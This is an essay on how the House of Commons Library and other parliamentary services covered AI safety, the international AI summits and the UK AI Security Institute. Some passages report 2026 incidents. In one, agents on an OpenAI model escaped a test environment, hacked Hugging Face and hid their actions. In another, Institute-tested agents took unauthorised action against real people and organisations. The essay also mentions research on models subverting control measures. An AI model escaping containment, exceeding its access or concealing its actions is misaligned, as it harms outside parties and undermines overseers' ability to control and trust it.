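# House of Commons Library coverage of AI safety, the Bletchley summit and the AI Safety Institute

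## The House of Commons Library and its publications on AI

The House of Commons Library is the research service of the elected chamber of the British Parliament. Its staff write neutral briefings on policy, law and statistics for Members of Parliament (MPs) of every party, and the Library makes most of these briefings public. Since 2023 its subjects have included artificial intelligence (AI) safety, the effort to prevent AI from causing harm. In November of that year the British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, and launched the AI Safety Institute, a public body, to test the most advanced AI models. MPs have since argued about how dangerous such models might become and whether Parliament should pass a law about them.

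### The service and its readers

Much of the Library's work is never published. MPs and their staff can send it questions in confidence, and its researchers will check a fact, analyse a policy or help with a reply to a constituent, according to the House of Commons Library's *Our values* page. The House of Commons Library (2025) reported more than 20,000 of these requests a year and about 50 new or updated publications a month. The published briefings are therefore a partial record of what the Library has told MPs about AI.

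The House of Commons Library publishes its work in several formats. A research briefing explains a subject, and its author may revise it for years. A debate pack is written for one particular debate, so it is usually shorter-lived. The Library also publishes brief articles, some labelled "Insight" and some in a series of quick reads for the MPs who entered Parliament in 2024. The Library applies these labels loosely. Its *Technology* list includes, as a research briefing, a paper written solely to prepare MPs for a March 2026 debate on British technology companies.

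Members cite Library briefings in the chamber, and a briefing can support an argument about AI safety even when it covers another subject. In a December 2025 debate on AI safety, an MP cited a Library briefing on data centres, according to the transcript at Westminster Brief. The briefing's figures were that data centres use 2.5% of the UK's electricity and that their consumption is expected to rise fourfold by 2030. The MP used them to argue for early regulation of AI, in a speech that also warned of losing control of the technology.

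### Impartiality, and why the Library makes no recommendations

The House of Commons Library's *Editorial policy* commits staff to accuracy and impartiality. On politically controversial topics, they often set out a variety of views, none of which should be taken as those of the author or the Library. The authors and the Director of Research decide what to include in a briefing and when to update it. Other Library staff review each publication. Which subjects the Library covers depends on researchers' time, parliamentary business, what MPs are asking about and current events.

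The policy does not explicitly ban recommendations, but it leaves little room for them, because a minister's ally and a member of the opposition must both be able to rely on the same paper. If a paper advised Parliament to license AI companies, one of the two would have reason to distrust the rest of it. A paper can report that a party has promised binding rules, that a research institute wants attention on present harms, or that a scientist expects catastrophe, giving the source each time.

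Select committees, which are cross-party groups of MPs who investigate a subject and publish their findings, are not under this restraint. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a report on AI safety and security, ends with conclusions and recommendations. It identifies gaps in British policy, including the lack of legal powers to obtain access to AI models. A Library author could report that finding to MPs but would have to attribute it to the committee.

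Attribution still requires judgement, because the editorial policy lets the authors choose whom to quote, in what order and at what length. Outside researchers have examined how well this works. Sun (2025), in *Measuring the impartiality of UK parliamentary research services*, studied the briefings using corpus linguistics (the computer-aided study of large bodies of text) because, Sun argues, they play a crucial part in MPs' work. Sun cites an earlier description of them as the "first port of call" for members.

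The Library has also published a statement on its own use of AI. People research, draft and review all its work, and they sometimes use AI tools to find information, refine a draft or make a document more accessible. The authors and the editorial team still decide the content, and the Library accepts full responsibility for everything it publishes.

The date on a briefing is the date of its last significant amendment. A paper first published in 2023 and substantially changed in 2026 will therefore carry the 2026 date, both on the paper and in the list of publications.

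### The Lords Library and POST

Two other offices in Parliament write impartial papers on AI, which are easily mistaken for the Commons Library's. One is the House of Lords Library, which serves the unelected second chamber. It produced a general briefing on AI in July 2023 and later one on autonomous AI and loss of control, which is when people can no longer oversee, correct or stop an AI system. It wrote the second briefing for a question to ministers that quoted a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service.

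The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) mainly supports the select committees of both Houses. POST and the Commons Library share a statement on AI tools, but their methods differ. Under POST's *Editorial policy*, authors often interview people in universities, industry and government, and may invite outside experts to review a paper before publication. POST's best-known format is the POSTnote. *A Short Guide to Police Complaints*, on w4mp, a website for MPs' staff, describes POSTnotes as four-page summaries reviewed by external experts.

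POST does not normally update its papers, so its POSTnote on the policy implications of AI, published on 9 January 2024, will probably continue to describe the debate as it stood two months after the Bletchley summit. The Commons Library tends to revise its papers, which gives MPs a more current text but leaves historians with less to work from.

### Narrow, general and frontier AI

The earliest trace of the Commons Library's definitions is in work by the House of Lords Library (2023) for a debate on 24 July 2023. That work used the Commons Library's account of the forms AI can take, which drew on research from Stanford University and other sources.

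In this account, narrow AI performs one specific task, such as recognising speech. It relies on specific datasets and cannot adapt to other tasks. Such systems are often tools meant to assist human workers, not replace them. General AI, also known as strong AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI), can learn and reason.

The terms "narrow" and "general" AI were already awkward in 2023. A chatbot that can translate a letter, write a program and summarise a court judgment is not narrow in the Library's sense, but few people at the time would have called it general in the full sense. That year the government adopted the term "frontier AI" for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Because that standard rises as the technology improves, a model at the frontier in 2023 is well behind it now. When the Business, Innovation, Science and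 Trade Committee described frontier AI in 2026, it stressed that these systems are general-purpose, whereas a conventional tool does one job.

The Commons Library's categories of AI also changed. *AI regulation in the UK* (Rough, 2026) still includes narrow AI in its summary, but now alongside generative AI, which creates new text or images from statistical patterns in data, and agentic AI, which goes further and makes decisions autonomously.

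### From the summit to the reading list

The House of Commons Library's *Technology* list contains no briefing devoted to the Bletchley summit from the months around it. The papers listed from September 2023 to January 2024 cover broadband, mobile roaming, a merger of phone companies, new defence technologies and online misinformation. This is weak evidence that the Library published nothing on the summit, because its staff revise and withdraw papers. At least one AI publication of August 2024 has since dropped out of the same list, and a summit briefing could have done so too.

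The first AI title still in the list after that gap is "AI in society", by Simon Brawley, published on 16 July 2024, twelve days after a general election had brought hundreds of new members into the Commons. The House of Commons Library's *Simon Brawley* page places it in the series "Research in brief: Quick reads for the 2024 Parliament", and it was meant as an introduction to the subject. Its short description cites gains of trillions of dollars a year for the world economy and higher labour productivity, along with experts' warnings that bias and misinformation may spread. The description does not mention the dangers that had occupied the government at Bletchley eight months earlier.

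A fuller guide, the reading list *Artificial intelligence* (2024), followed on 20 August. It covers what AI is, government policy and regulation, the use of AI in different sectors, and safety and ethics. In *AI*, a note for the law firm Burges Salmon, Whittaker recommended it as a useful starting point and observed that the Library had not presented it as comprehensive.

The most substantial part of the summary explains how the UK regulated AI. The UK had no law specific to AI. Existing regulators oversaw it where it was used, so financial services law, for instance, applied to AI in a bank. The Conservative government's white paper of March 2023, which set out its policy plans, had kept this arrangement and added five principles for regulators to apply, without at first putting them into law. Labour, which won the 2024 election, had promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing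 the most powerful models.

The reading list begins its discussion of safety with the government's definition, the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, whether accidental or deliberate. It then gives most of its space to problems familiar from systems already in use. These include the "black box problem", in which people can see a system's inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it reached its answer, and embedded bias, in which a system that learns from data shaped by past inequality will reproduce that inequality in its output. The list then covers privacy and security, and ends with a short passage on loss of control that describes the debate over existential risk as contentious.

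### The debate pack and the 2026 briefings

Sixteen months passed before AI safety appeared in the title of a paper still on the list, the debate pack "Debate on AI safety", dated 9 December 2025. Iqbal Mohamed MP opened the debate at 2.30pm the next day in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber, as the House of Commons Library had announced. Members had about a day to read the pack. Under its policy, the Library aims to produce shorter briefings of this kind for the most important debates that do not concern legislation.

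Other AI papers from this period are narrower, covering the use of AI in government departments, its effect on intellectual property, and the labelling of AI-generated content. By then the general introduction was "AI regulation in the UK", by Elizabeth Rough. The edition of 31 March 2026 has three chapters, which introduce AI, describe government policy since 2021 and list further reading. According to the contents page, about two pages cover Labour's approach to regulating AI and about six cover its wider AI policy. For AI safety, Rough refers readers to a separate publication.

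This briefing probably replaced the reading list, although the evidence is circumstantial. The two begin their explanations of AI in nearly the same words, and the newer paper still has two sections of further reading, which look like the remains of a reading list. Its reference number also suggests an older document, because the edition of 14 October 2026 is CBP-10003 in the House of Commons feed of publications, while papers new that month had numbers above 12,200. It seems that Rough or a colleague revised an older document under a new title, and the August 2024 version disappeared from the list because the new one had replaced it. The regulation briefing is also first in a House of Commons Library list on technology, above a paper for a Westminster Hall debate on digital exclusion.

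*AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing dated 12 October, is the Library's fullest treatment of the subject. It explains, under three headings, what AI safety is, what the risks and harms are, and how governments and others are dealing with them. The briefing appears to be new, because its number, CBP-12231, is among those given to new papers that October.

The first part follows the editorial policy. Rough begins with the government's definition of AI safety, attributes it to the government, and adds that the concept is still emerging. People disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. They also disagree about method, and Rough explains two approaches without choosing between them. Technical approaches try to build systems that are reliable, secure and follow instructions, and often test them in research settings before release. A sociotechnical approach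 examines both the system and the society in which people design and use it, since a model that behaves well in the laboratory may still do harm in a hospital or a benefits office.

The account of risk follows an AI system from development to use. A diagnostic tool may work less well for patients from ethnic minorities if its training data underrepresents them. Criminals may use AI to mount cyberattacks more quickly and on a larger scale, and others may use it to help develop biological weapons. Commercial systems have filters against such uses, but Rough describes these filters as fallible. The account ends with the possibility of a superintelligence beyond human control, which it treats as a matter of continuing debate.

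Rough records that Labour's promised law on the most powerful AI models has not arrived. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows ministers to make regulations on AI safety, particularly against illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used the power by October. The Library's firmest publishing aim is to brief MPs on every major government bill before its first full debate, but there has been no bill on frontier AI. Its coverage has therefore depended on backbench debates and its authors' judgement of what was topical.

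The briefing describes the summits and the testing institute that the government had relied on. It also covers several incidents from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended. In one, agents running on an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment during an internal evaluation, reached the internet, hacked into the machine learning company Hugging Face and took steps to hide what they had done. The government responded by announcing a team to deal with incidents involving AI agents.

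## The summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris

The first of the global summits that Rough mentions took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park in Buckinghamshire, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. According to the UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the organisers wanted to bring together governments, leading AI companies, civil society groups and researchers. A week later, Michelle Donelan, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, reported the results to Parliament.

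Her department's written statement, UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), lists five objectives. The government sought a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and a continuing international process for dealing with them. It also wanted to settle what individual companies should do to make their models safer, and to find areas for joint research, such as how to evaluate a model's capabilities. Finally, it aimed to show how safe development would let people use AI for good.

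Donelan defended the summit's guest list in the Commons, according to Parallel Parliament's transcript, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). Some MPs had objected to inviting China, and she said that nobody could have a substantive conversation about AI without the leading AI nations. A Labour MP asked why the creative industries were not represented. Donelan answered that a two-day meeting on frontier AI could not include everybody, and that ministers had held separate roundtables with the sector. A Scottish National Party MP complained that the government had excluded the devolved administrations, and she replied that AI was not a devolved matter.

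### The Bletchley Declaration and the testing agreement

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China and India, signed the Bletchley Declaration. According to ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval*, the signatories recognised that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident, and named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as areas of concern.

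The signatories described two ways such harm might arise. People might misuse a system on purpose, or there could be "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment means the match between what a system does and what people want it to do. The signatories added that the risks are hard to predict because nobody fully understands the capabilities involved. They did not predict that people would lose control of AI, but they acknowledged the possibility in a text that both the United States and China accepted.

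The Declaration's commitments are light given the severity of the risks it describes. The signatories agreed to work together on a scientific understanding of those risks and to develop policies suited to their own circumstances. They also said that companies developing frontier AI have a particularly strong responsibility for safety. The Declaration requires no domestic changes from governments, sets no standard that a model must meet before release, and creates no body to monitor governments or companies.

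The agreement on safety testing was more concrete. Donelan told MPs that the summit had secured government-led testing of models before their release, and called this "truly a game changer". The UK Parliament statement is more qualified. Countries committed to developing state-led evaluation and safety research "depending on their circumstances". Companies agreed to support "appropriate" independent testing of the next versions of their models, but the statement does not define "appropriate". Britain's contribution was the new AI Safety Institute. Before the summit, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had published safety policies at the government's encouragement, so outsiders could at least hold them to those policies.

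The summit's other lasting product was an independent "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, which the countries at Bletchley agreed to support, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. A group of academics would write the text, with advice from a panel of representatives from the participating countries. It became the International AI Safety Report. An interim version appeared in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit, and the writers presented the full report in Paris the following February. According to the UK government, neither governments nor industry influenced the content, although industry and civil society reviewed drafts. British sources give slightly different counts of the countries involved. The government's later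 account says 30 nations agreed to support the report, while Donelan counted 28 countries and the EU as signatories of the Declaration.

### Two objections in the Commons

Matt Rodda, speaking for Labour, welcomed the summit but pointed out that every commitment made there was voluntary. He asked how ministers would compel a new company with advanced models to join the scheme, and what would happen if an existing member stopped cooperating. Labour wanted binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. Donelan replied that a bill would take about a year, and the next generation of models would arrive within six months. She also thought that the government needed to understand the risks better before it wrote long-term rules. This is a fair argument for starting with a voluntary agreement, but it leaves open what would happen if a company withdrew.

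Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the Commons science committee, congratulated the government but was worried about the summit's focus. He said it was vital to deal with the "here-and-now risks" of AI that people were already using. His committee made the same case that week in its notice for a hearing on 8 November, published by UK Parliament, where it listed the worsening of existing biases and the spread of discriminatory and misleading material among its "urgent concerns". The witnesses that day were Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative at the summit, and Emran Mian, a senior official in Donelan's department, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023).

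Clark wanted a law requiring regulators to have regard to the principles in the March white paper. The government had said it expected to legislate, but the bill was missing from the King's Speech, the annual list of planned laws. Donelan told him that Parliament would "eventually have to legislate" and that there was no need to rush.

The written statement deals more directly with Clark's point about priorities. Participants at Bletchley had disagreed about which risks should come first, and they noted that work on frontier AI did not rule out work on existing harms. That is plainly right, but it does less to answer Clark, who was asking what the government would do about present harms and whose proposed remedy was not on its legislative programme. In evidence published by UK Parliament, Donelan confirmed to the science committee that there would be no AI bill that session, and cited the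 testing agreement as a sign that Britain was taking the initiative.

### Seoul and the companies' promises

The UK and South Korea co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Parallel Parliament's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records Saqib Bhatti, a junior minister, presenting it to MPs as a continuation of Bletchley's work. The summit's scope had already widened beyond safety, and the leaders' text was titled the Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI. The leaders reaffirmed their commitment to safety and supported putting into practice the Hiroshima code, an existing international code of conduct for AI developers.

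The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), an annex, was narrower. Ten countries and the EU agreed to launch a network of publicly backed AI safety institutes, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *AI Seoul Summit Rundown*. China, which had signed at Bletchley, was not one of the ten. Bhatti also told MPs that countries would develop proposals on specific AI risks before the next summit in Paris, according to Streetguide's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

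Sixteen companies went further than the governments by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu AI of China. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, explaining how it would assess its most advanced models for severe risks. The framework would set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable unless the company could reduce it. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below these thresholds.

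On paper this is the strongest promise to come out of any of the summits, because it includes a condition for stopping. Its weakness is that the company chooses the threshold, measures the model and decides whether the safeguards are good enough, though it may consult governments and outside experts. A firm that sets strict thresholds can also lose ground to a rival that keeps the same promise with loose ones.

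MPs later asked whether the companies were honouring these promises. Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, replied on 7 July 2025 in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence: Safety*, that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements. Clark added that the Institute was discussing with all major developers how to put their frameworks into practice. The answer gave MPs little basis for judging whether any particular company was keeping its promises.

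The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* discussed a once-reported plan for a bill that would make the voluntary commitments binding. No such bill has appeared. In September 2026 the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to the new AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, asking for an update on several recent issues, beginning with the escape of OpenAI's agents from their test limits (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Two months later, with Rodda's 2023 question still unanswered in law, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed independent verification of safety claims and a "power to stop" among the gaps in British policy.

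### Paris, New Delhi and after

France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, dropping the word "safety". It was much larger than Bletchley, with more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, and also served as a showcase for investors. France announced commitments of more than €109 billion for its AI sector, according to *France’s AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The summit produced a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI for people and the planet. Its priorities included making AI more accessible, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*. China, India, Japan, Australia and Canada were among the 61 signatories, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign.

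Downing Street said the text did not reflect the government's position on "opportunity and security" and lacked "practical clarity" on how the world should govern AI. It denied that American objections to the wording had influenced the decision (The Independent, *AI communique did not reflect UK’s stance on ‘opportunity and security’*, 2025). The government also cited national security. The minister responsible for AI was less specific, saying there were parts of the agreement "that we didn't quite agree with" (Figueiredo and Hersey, *UK just ‘didn't agree’ with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*, 2025).

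Five months later a member of the House of Lords asked about the refusal again. In a letter of reply, the minister Twycross (2025) wrote that the UK had agreed with much of the declaration but had wanted more practical clarity on global governance. Britain had signed other agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit, so the government probably did not refuse simply because it disliked the subject of sustainability.

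Critics thought the refusal was a mistake, whatever the motive. The fact-checking charity Full Fact argued in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) that it damaged Britain's credibility. The law firm Pinsent Masons warned that others might see it as harming the UK's leading role in AI collaboration, which had rested on Bletchley. There was speculation at the time that ministers wanted to stay close to Washington, but CSIS judged that the two governments had very different reasons for refusing. British ministers made the same complaint about governance in February and in July. That explanation does not rule out a wish to avoid a quarrel with the Americans, and it is unclear from the public record how much that mattered.

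India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Narayan attended for the UK, as the chair of the Joint Committee on Human Rights mentioned when Narayan gave evidence soon afterwards. The second International AI Safety Report, by more than 100 independent experts, had come out on 3 February, according to Hill Dickinson's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Britain has since returned to safety as a diplomatic theme. In *Artificial Intelligence: International Cooperation*, a minister told the Lords that Britain chairs an international network on measuring and evaluating advanced AI, whose members include the US, France and the EU. On 3 December 2026 another minister told MPs that the Prime Minister would put AI safety at the top of the agenda when the UK presides over the G20 group of large economies. That answer, UK Parliament's *USA: Anthropic* (2026), also mentions the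 Prime Minister's call for international agreement on four "guardrails".

### What the two Libraries told their members

The summary of the Commons Library's October 2026 briefing on AI safety covers these three years of diplomacy in one clause. Rough writes that, without a new regulatory framework, the government has relied on "non-legislative approaches", including holding global safety summits and setting up institutions to test AI. The summary doesn't name any of the summits or mention the Declaration, the testing agreement, the companies' promises or the refusal in Paris. The full briefing is longer, but many busy readers will read only the summary.

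The clause is right about the legal position. Rough places it just after Labour's unfulfilled promise of binding regulation, so an MP can see that the government pursued the summits instead of legislating. But the clause doesn't distinguish between a declaration by governments, an agreement to test models and a company's promise to halt development. All three are non-legislative, but their signatories agreed to very different things.

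Rough begins the briefing with the government's definition of AI safety, which comes from the introduction to the Bletchley summit, so the Library's readers start from the host's description of what the meeting was about.

The summits are no more prominent in the Library's other papers. In the Library's *Debate Pack* listing, the entry for the December 2025 pack on AI safety gives only the debate's time and the name of the MP opening it. In the March 2026 briefing "AI regulation in the UK", Rough organises the policy chapter by government and then turns to outside commentary and European law. No summit appears in its headings.

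The House of Lords Library gave members a fuller account in January 2026. It quoted the Bletchley Declaration on misuse and control, explained that the Seoul leaders had reaffirmed their commitment to safety, and recorded that the current government had not signed the statement in Paris. It said the UK had adopted "non-statutory principles" on loss of control by signing the declarations. "Non-statutory" is accurate, but "principles" is a little generous for the passage it quotes, in which governments acknowledge a danger and agree to study it.

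The Lords Library briefing also has gaps. Its section on the summits covers what governments signed at Seoul but omits the promises made by 16 companies, which bear more directly on loss of control than the leaders' text does. It describes the Paris communiqué as dealing mainly with inclusivity and sustainability but does not explain why Britain refused to sign, so a reader could easily conclude that Britain had objected to those themes. Downing Street had given its reasons eleven months before the briefing, and the Lords Library could have attributed them to the government without endorsing them.

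## The AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute

In Britain, the AI Safety Institute became responsible for the testing that ministers had announced at Bletchley. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had set up earlier in 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which presented the new body to Parliament, states that the institute's mission is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

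The paper gives two reasons for a government to test AI itself. Companies were running most of the evaluations of the most advanced models, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some evaluations also require very sensitive national security knowledge, which only governments have.

The Institute's three functions were to evaluate advanced AI systems, carry out basic safety research, and help governments, companies, academics and the public exchange information. Its first evaluations would cover misuse by malicious actors, harms to society such as bias and manipulation, the strength of a system's safeguards, and loss of control.

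The Institute is part of a government department, and no Act of Parliament created it. In November 2026 the page on its website introducing *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) still placed it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. That is probably out of date, because in September the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had addressed the AI minister at the Cabinet Office and a merged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

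### The new name

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the new name reflected a focus on AI risks with security implications, such as weapons development, cyber-attacks and crime. Kyle's written statement, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Security Institute* (2025), argues more broadly that democracies had to work together to keep their lead in AI and protect values such as freedom and openness. It adds that this would make their citizens the first to receive the economic benefits.

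The change raised a worry that the Institute would study only the misuse of AI and neglect what AI might do by itself. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* compared an exclusive focus on misuse to worrying about who the pilot is while ignoring the safety of the aeroplane. It did not object to the name, and its main concern was that the American equivalent should keep studying both kinds of risk.

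The British Institute continued to study both. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, lists six areas of risk, including autonomous systems. Researchers in that area investigate whether models can subvert the measures meant to control them, and whether models are inclined to try. In February 2026 the Institute also announced grants to 60 alignment projects. Its directors wrote to the Prime Minister in November 2026, warning that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they were highly uncertain about this. The Prime Minister read the passage to a committee of MPs, according to the transcript Byrne (2026) published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

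The work does seem to have narrowed in another respect. The 2023 paper listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the harms the Institute would evaluate. The 2025 agenda mentions neither in its descriptions of the six areas, which the Institute chose for their potential to cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security. The Institute still does social research, and has since published studies of chatbots and voters, AI persuasion and productivity at work. But an MP worried about discrimination by an automated benefits system would probably get less help from its work than the 2023 paper promised.

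### Testing, tools and grants

The Institute tests models before and after release, by agreement with their developers. In its cyber security work, for example, staff first run automated tasks of increasing difficulty, the hardest of which need roughly the skills of a human expert. They had built more than 80 of these evaluations by May 2025. Automated tests often underestimate what a determined attacker could get from a model, so specialists in AI and cyber security then probe it by hand. The Institute reports any weaknesses to the developer, which decides what to do about them.

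To test whether AI models would help with crime, researchers wrote a large set of requests, including one about embezzling money without alerting the auditors, and put them to a range of models. Another AI model then graded each reply as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. The Institute acknowledges that this method covered only text and single questions, whereas a real criminal could keep asking.

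The Institute also evaluates open-weight models, which it can study without a company's cooperation because anyone can download and run them. In July 2026 it found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

Much of the Institute's work is free for others to use. It released Inspect, a software framework for evaluating language models, in April 2024, and later released tools for studying AI agents, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that safety charities around the world have adopted the Institute's tools. They also credit the Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, and with attracting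 leading technical staff despite paying less than companies do.

The latest published total for models tested is "over 30", from *Artificial Intelligence: Testing*, a ministerial answer of 28 October 2025. The Institute has since evaluated several more, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the true figure is now higher. Staff figures are older. In its May 2024 progress report, the Institute said its technical team had more than 30 researchers, a number that has very probably grown since. A year later, the Institute described itself as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security.

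Its budget is harder to establish, because ministers announce the Institute's funding together with money for other things. The Alignment Project, which funds outside research, has up to £27 million to distribute, according to *Artificial Intelligence: National Security*, an answer of 5 March 2026. A consortium provides that money, so not all of it is the Institute's. The November 2026 Budget provided another £500 million, but this has to cover frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). A government spokesperson said in September that Britain had the best-funded institute of its kind in the world, but gave no figure.

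The Institute, whose job includes advising others on AI security, has also had a serious accident. During a routine cyber evaluation in the summer of 2026, AI agents that it had intentionally given internet access took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Narayan (2026) told MPs in *Artificial intelligence update* that the Institute stopped the work, investigated and published the results. It then began tightening limits on internet access and monitoring its tests in real time. Narayan added that existing security practices and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented this incident and similar ones at OpenAI and Anthropic.

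### The model Anthropic withheld

The founding paper describes the Institute as "not a regulator". It does not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one, so a company can legally release a model after the Institute has found a dangerous weakness in it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in November 2026 that voluntary cooperation could not guarantee that companies would give access to new models before release, disclose incidents, or act when their safety assessments differed from the Institute's.

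The problem of access had become public two months earlier, on 9 September, when the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the Institute. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, identified the model as Mythos 5.1 and said this was the first time Anthropic had left the Institute out of its pre-release evaluations. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, also attributed the decision to the company.

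The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about the report that day. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and said it could also help keep people safer, according to *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, a Press Association story published by AJ Bell. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said the Institute was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. MPs learned nothing from OpenAI's cooperation about the model Anthropic had kept back.

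The dispute then spread to both OpenAI and Anthropic. By 25 September the White House had asked them to hold new models back from the British testers until the United States had reviewed them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted the explanation: "Because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, pointed out that this was Anthropic's second missed test in a month.

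In October the Trump administration reversed its request, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan said on 12 October that the Institute would keep its pre-release access to frontier models, according to Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026). The uncertainty had lasted about five weeks, during which the British government could ask for access but had no legal power to insist on it.

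A British law might not have solved the problem. Most leading developers are based in the United States or China, beyond the reach of British courts, as the business committee acknowledged. A company might have had to choose between a legal duty in London and a request from the White House. A law would at least have given companies that wanted to do business in Britain a stronger reason to comply. But compulsion could strain the Institute's good relations with developers, which are part of its value. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the Institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew louder.

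The Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to the Institute's director, Henry de Zoete, on 7 September to ask him to arrange a meeting urgently. The committee had first asked for a meeting in July, but nobody had confirmed the request until the week of the letter.

### The promised law

Labour's manifesto promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful AI models, and the King's Speech of July 2024 repeated the promise in softer language. In November 2024, Kyle said the government would turn the Institute into an arm's-length body, one that operates at some distance from ministers. As of early December 2026, the government had not introduced a bill to set the rules or to change the Institute's status.

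Ministers' answers show the commitment weakening. In October 2025 a questioner asked the government to assess how compulsory testing before release would affect the risk to the public. Narayan described the voluntary arrangement and gave the number of models tested, but did not assess a compulsory one. By March 2026 the government was saying that it would legislate on AI "where needed", on the basis of evidence of serious gaps. This is close to the position of the previous Conservative government, which said in February 2024 that it would legislate only when confident that this was the right thing to do.

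In a Lords debate in June 2026, a peer said the government was legislating on cyber security but had hesitated over AI safety, and asked when its consultation would begin, according to Westminster Brief. The summer's incidents increased the pressure. On 4 September, the chair of the science committee asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Three days later, in a statement to MPs, Narayan announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one on responding to incidents involving AI agents, and promoted the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill would require essential services such as hospitals and energy companies to defend themselves better, but it would not require AI developers to submit models for testing.

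On 30 November Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and four principles for an international agreement. One principle is that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing the risks. The Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham asked companies to be transparent in the meantime and offered them the Institute's help evaluating their models. The announcement did not include an AI bill, so companies remain free to decline.

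### How the Library described the Institute and the law

The Commons Library's reading list *Artificial intelligence* came out in August 2024, nine months after the Institute's launch, but its summary does not name the Institute. It quotes both of Labour's promises and says only that they "indicate" that the new government was looking to take a different approach.

The public entry for the December 2025 debate pack mentions neither the Institute nor the delayed law. In the debate, Iqbal Mohamed thanked two people from PauseAI, a group campaigning to halt the development of the most powerful AI, for helping him prepare. He also encouraged all MPs to read the briefing PauseAI had sent them, according to the transcript at Parallel Parliament (2025). The Library's impartial pack was therefore particularly useful that day, but it is less so now because it predates the Crime and Policing Act 2026,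 the summer's incidents and the dispute over access.

Rough's March 2026 briefing, "AI regulation in the UK", is accurate on the main legal point, that Britain has no law specific to AI, but none of its headings names the Institute. Its summary recommends a separate publication on AI safety, which at that date was probably the debate pack. If so, MPs who wanted to read about the Institute had to consult a paper written for a debate three months earlier.

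In the summary of the October 2026 briefing on AI safety, Rough introduces the Institute as the first state-backed organisation anywhere to work on advanced AI safety in the public interest. The wording is very close to the government's own in 2023, and the summary links to a government page but does not attribute the claim in the text. The claim also needs qualifying, because the founding paper had already said much the same of the Frontier AI Taskforce.

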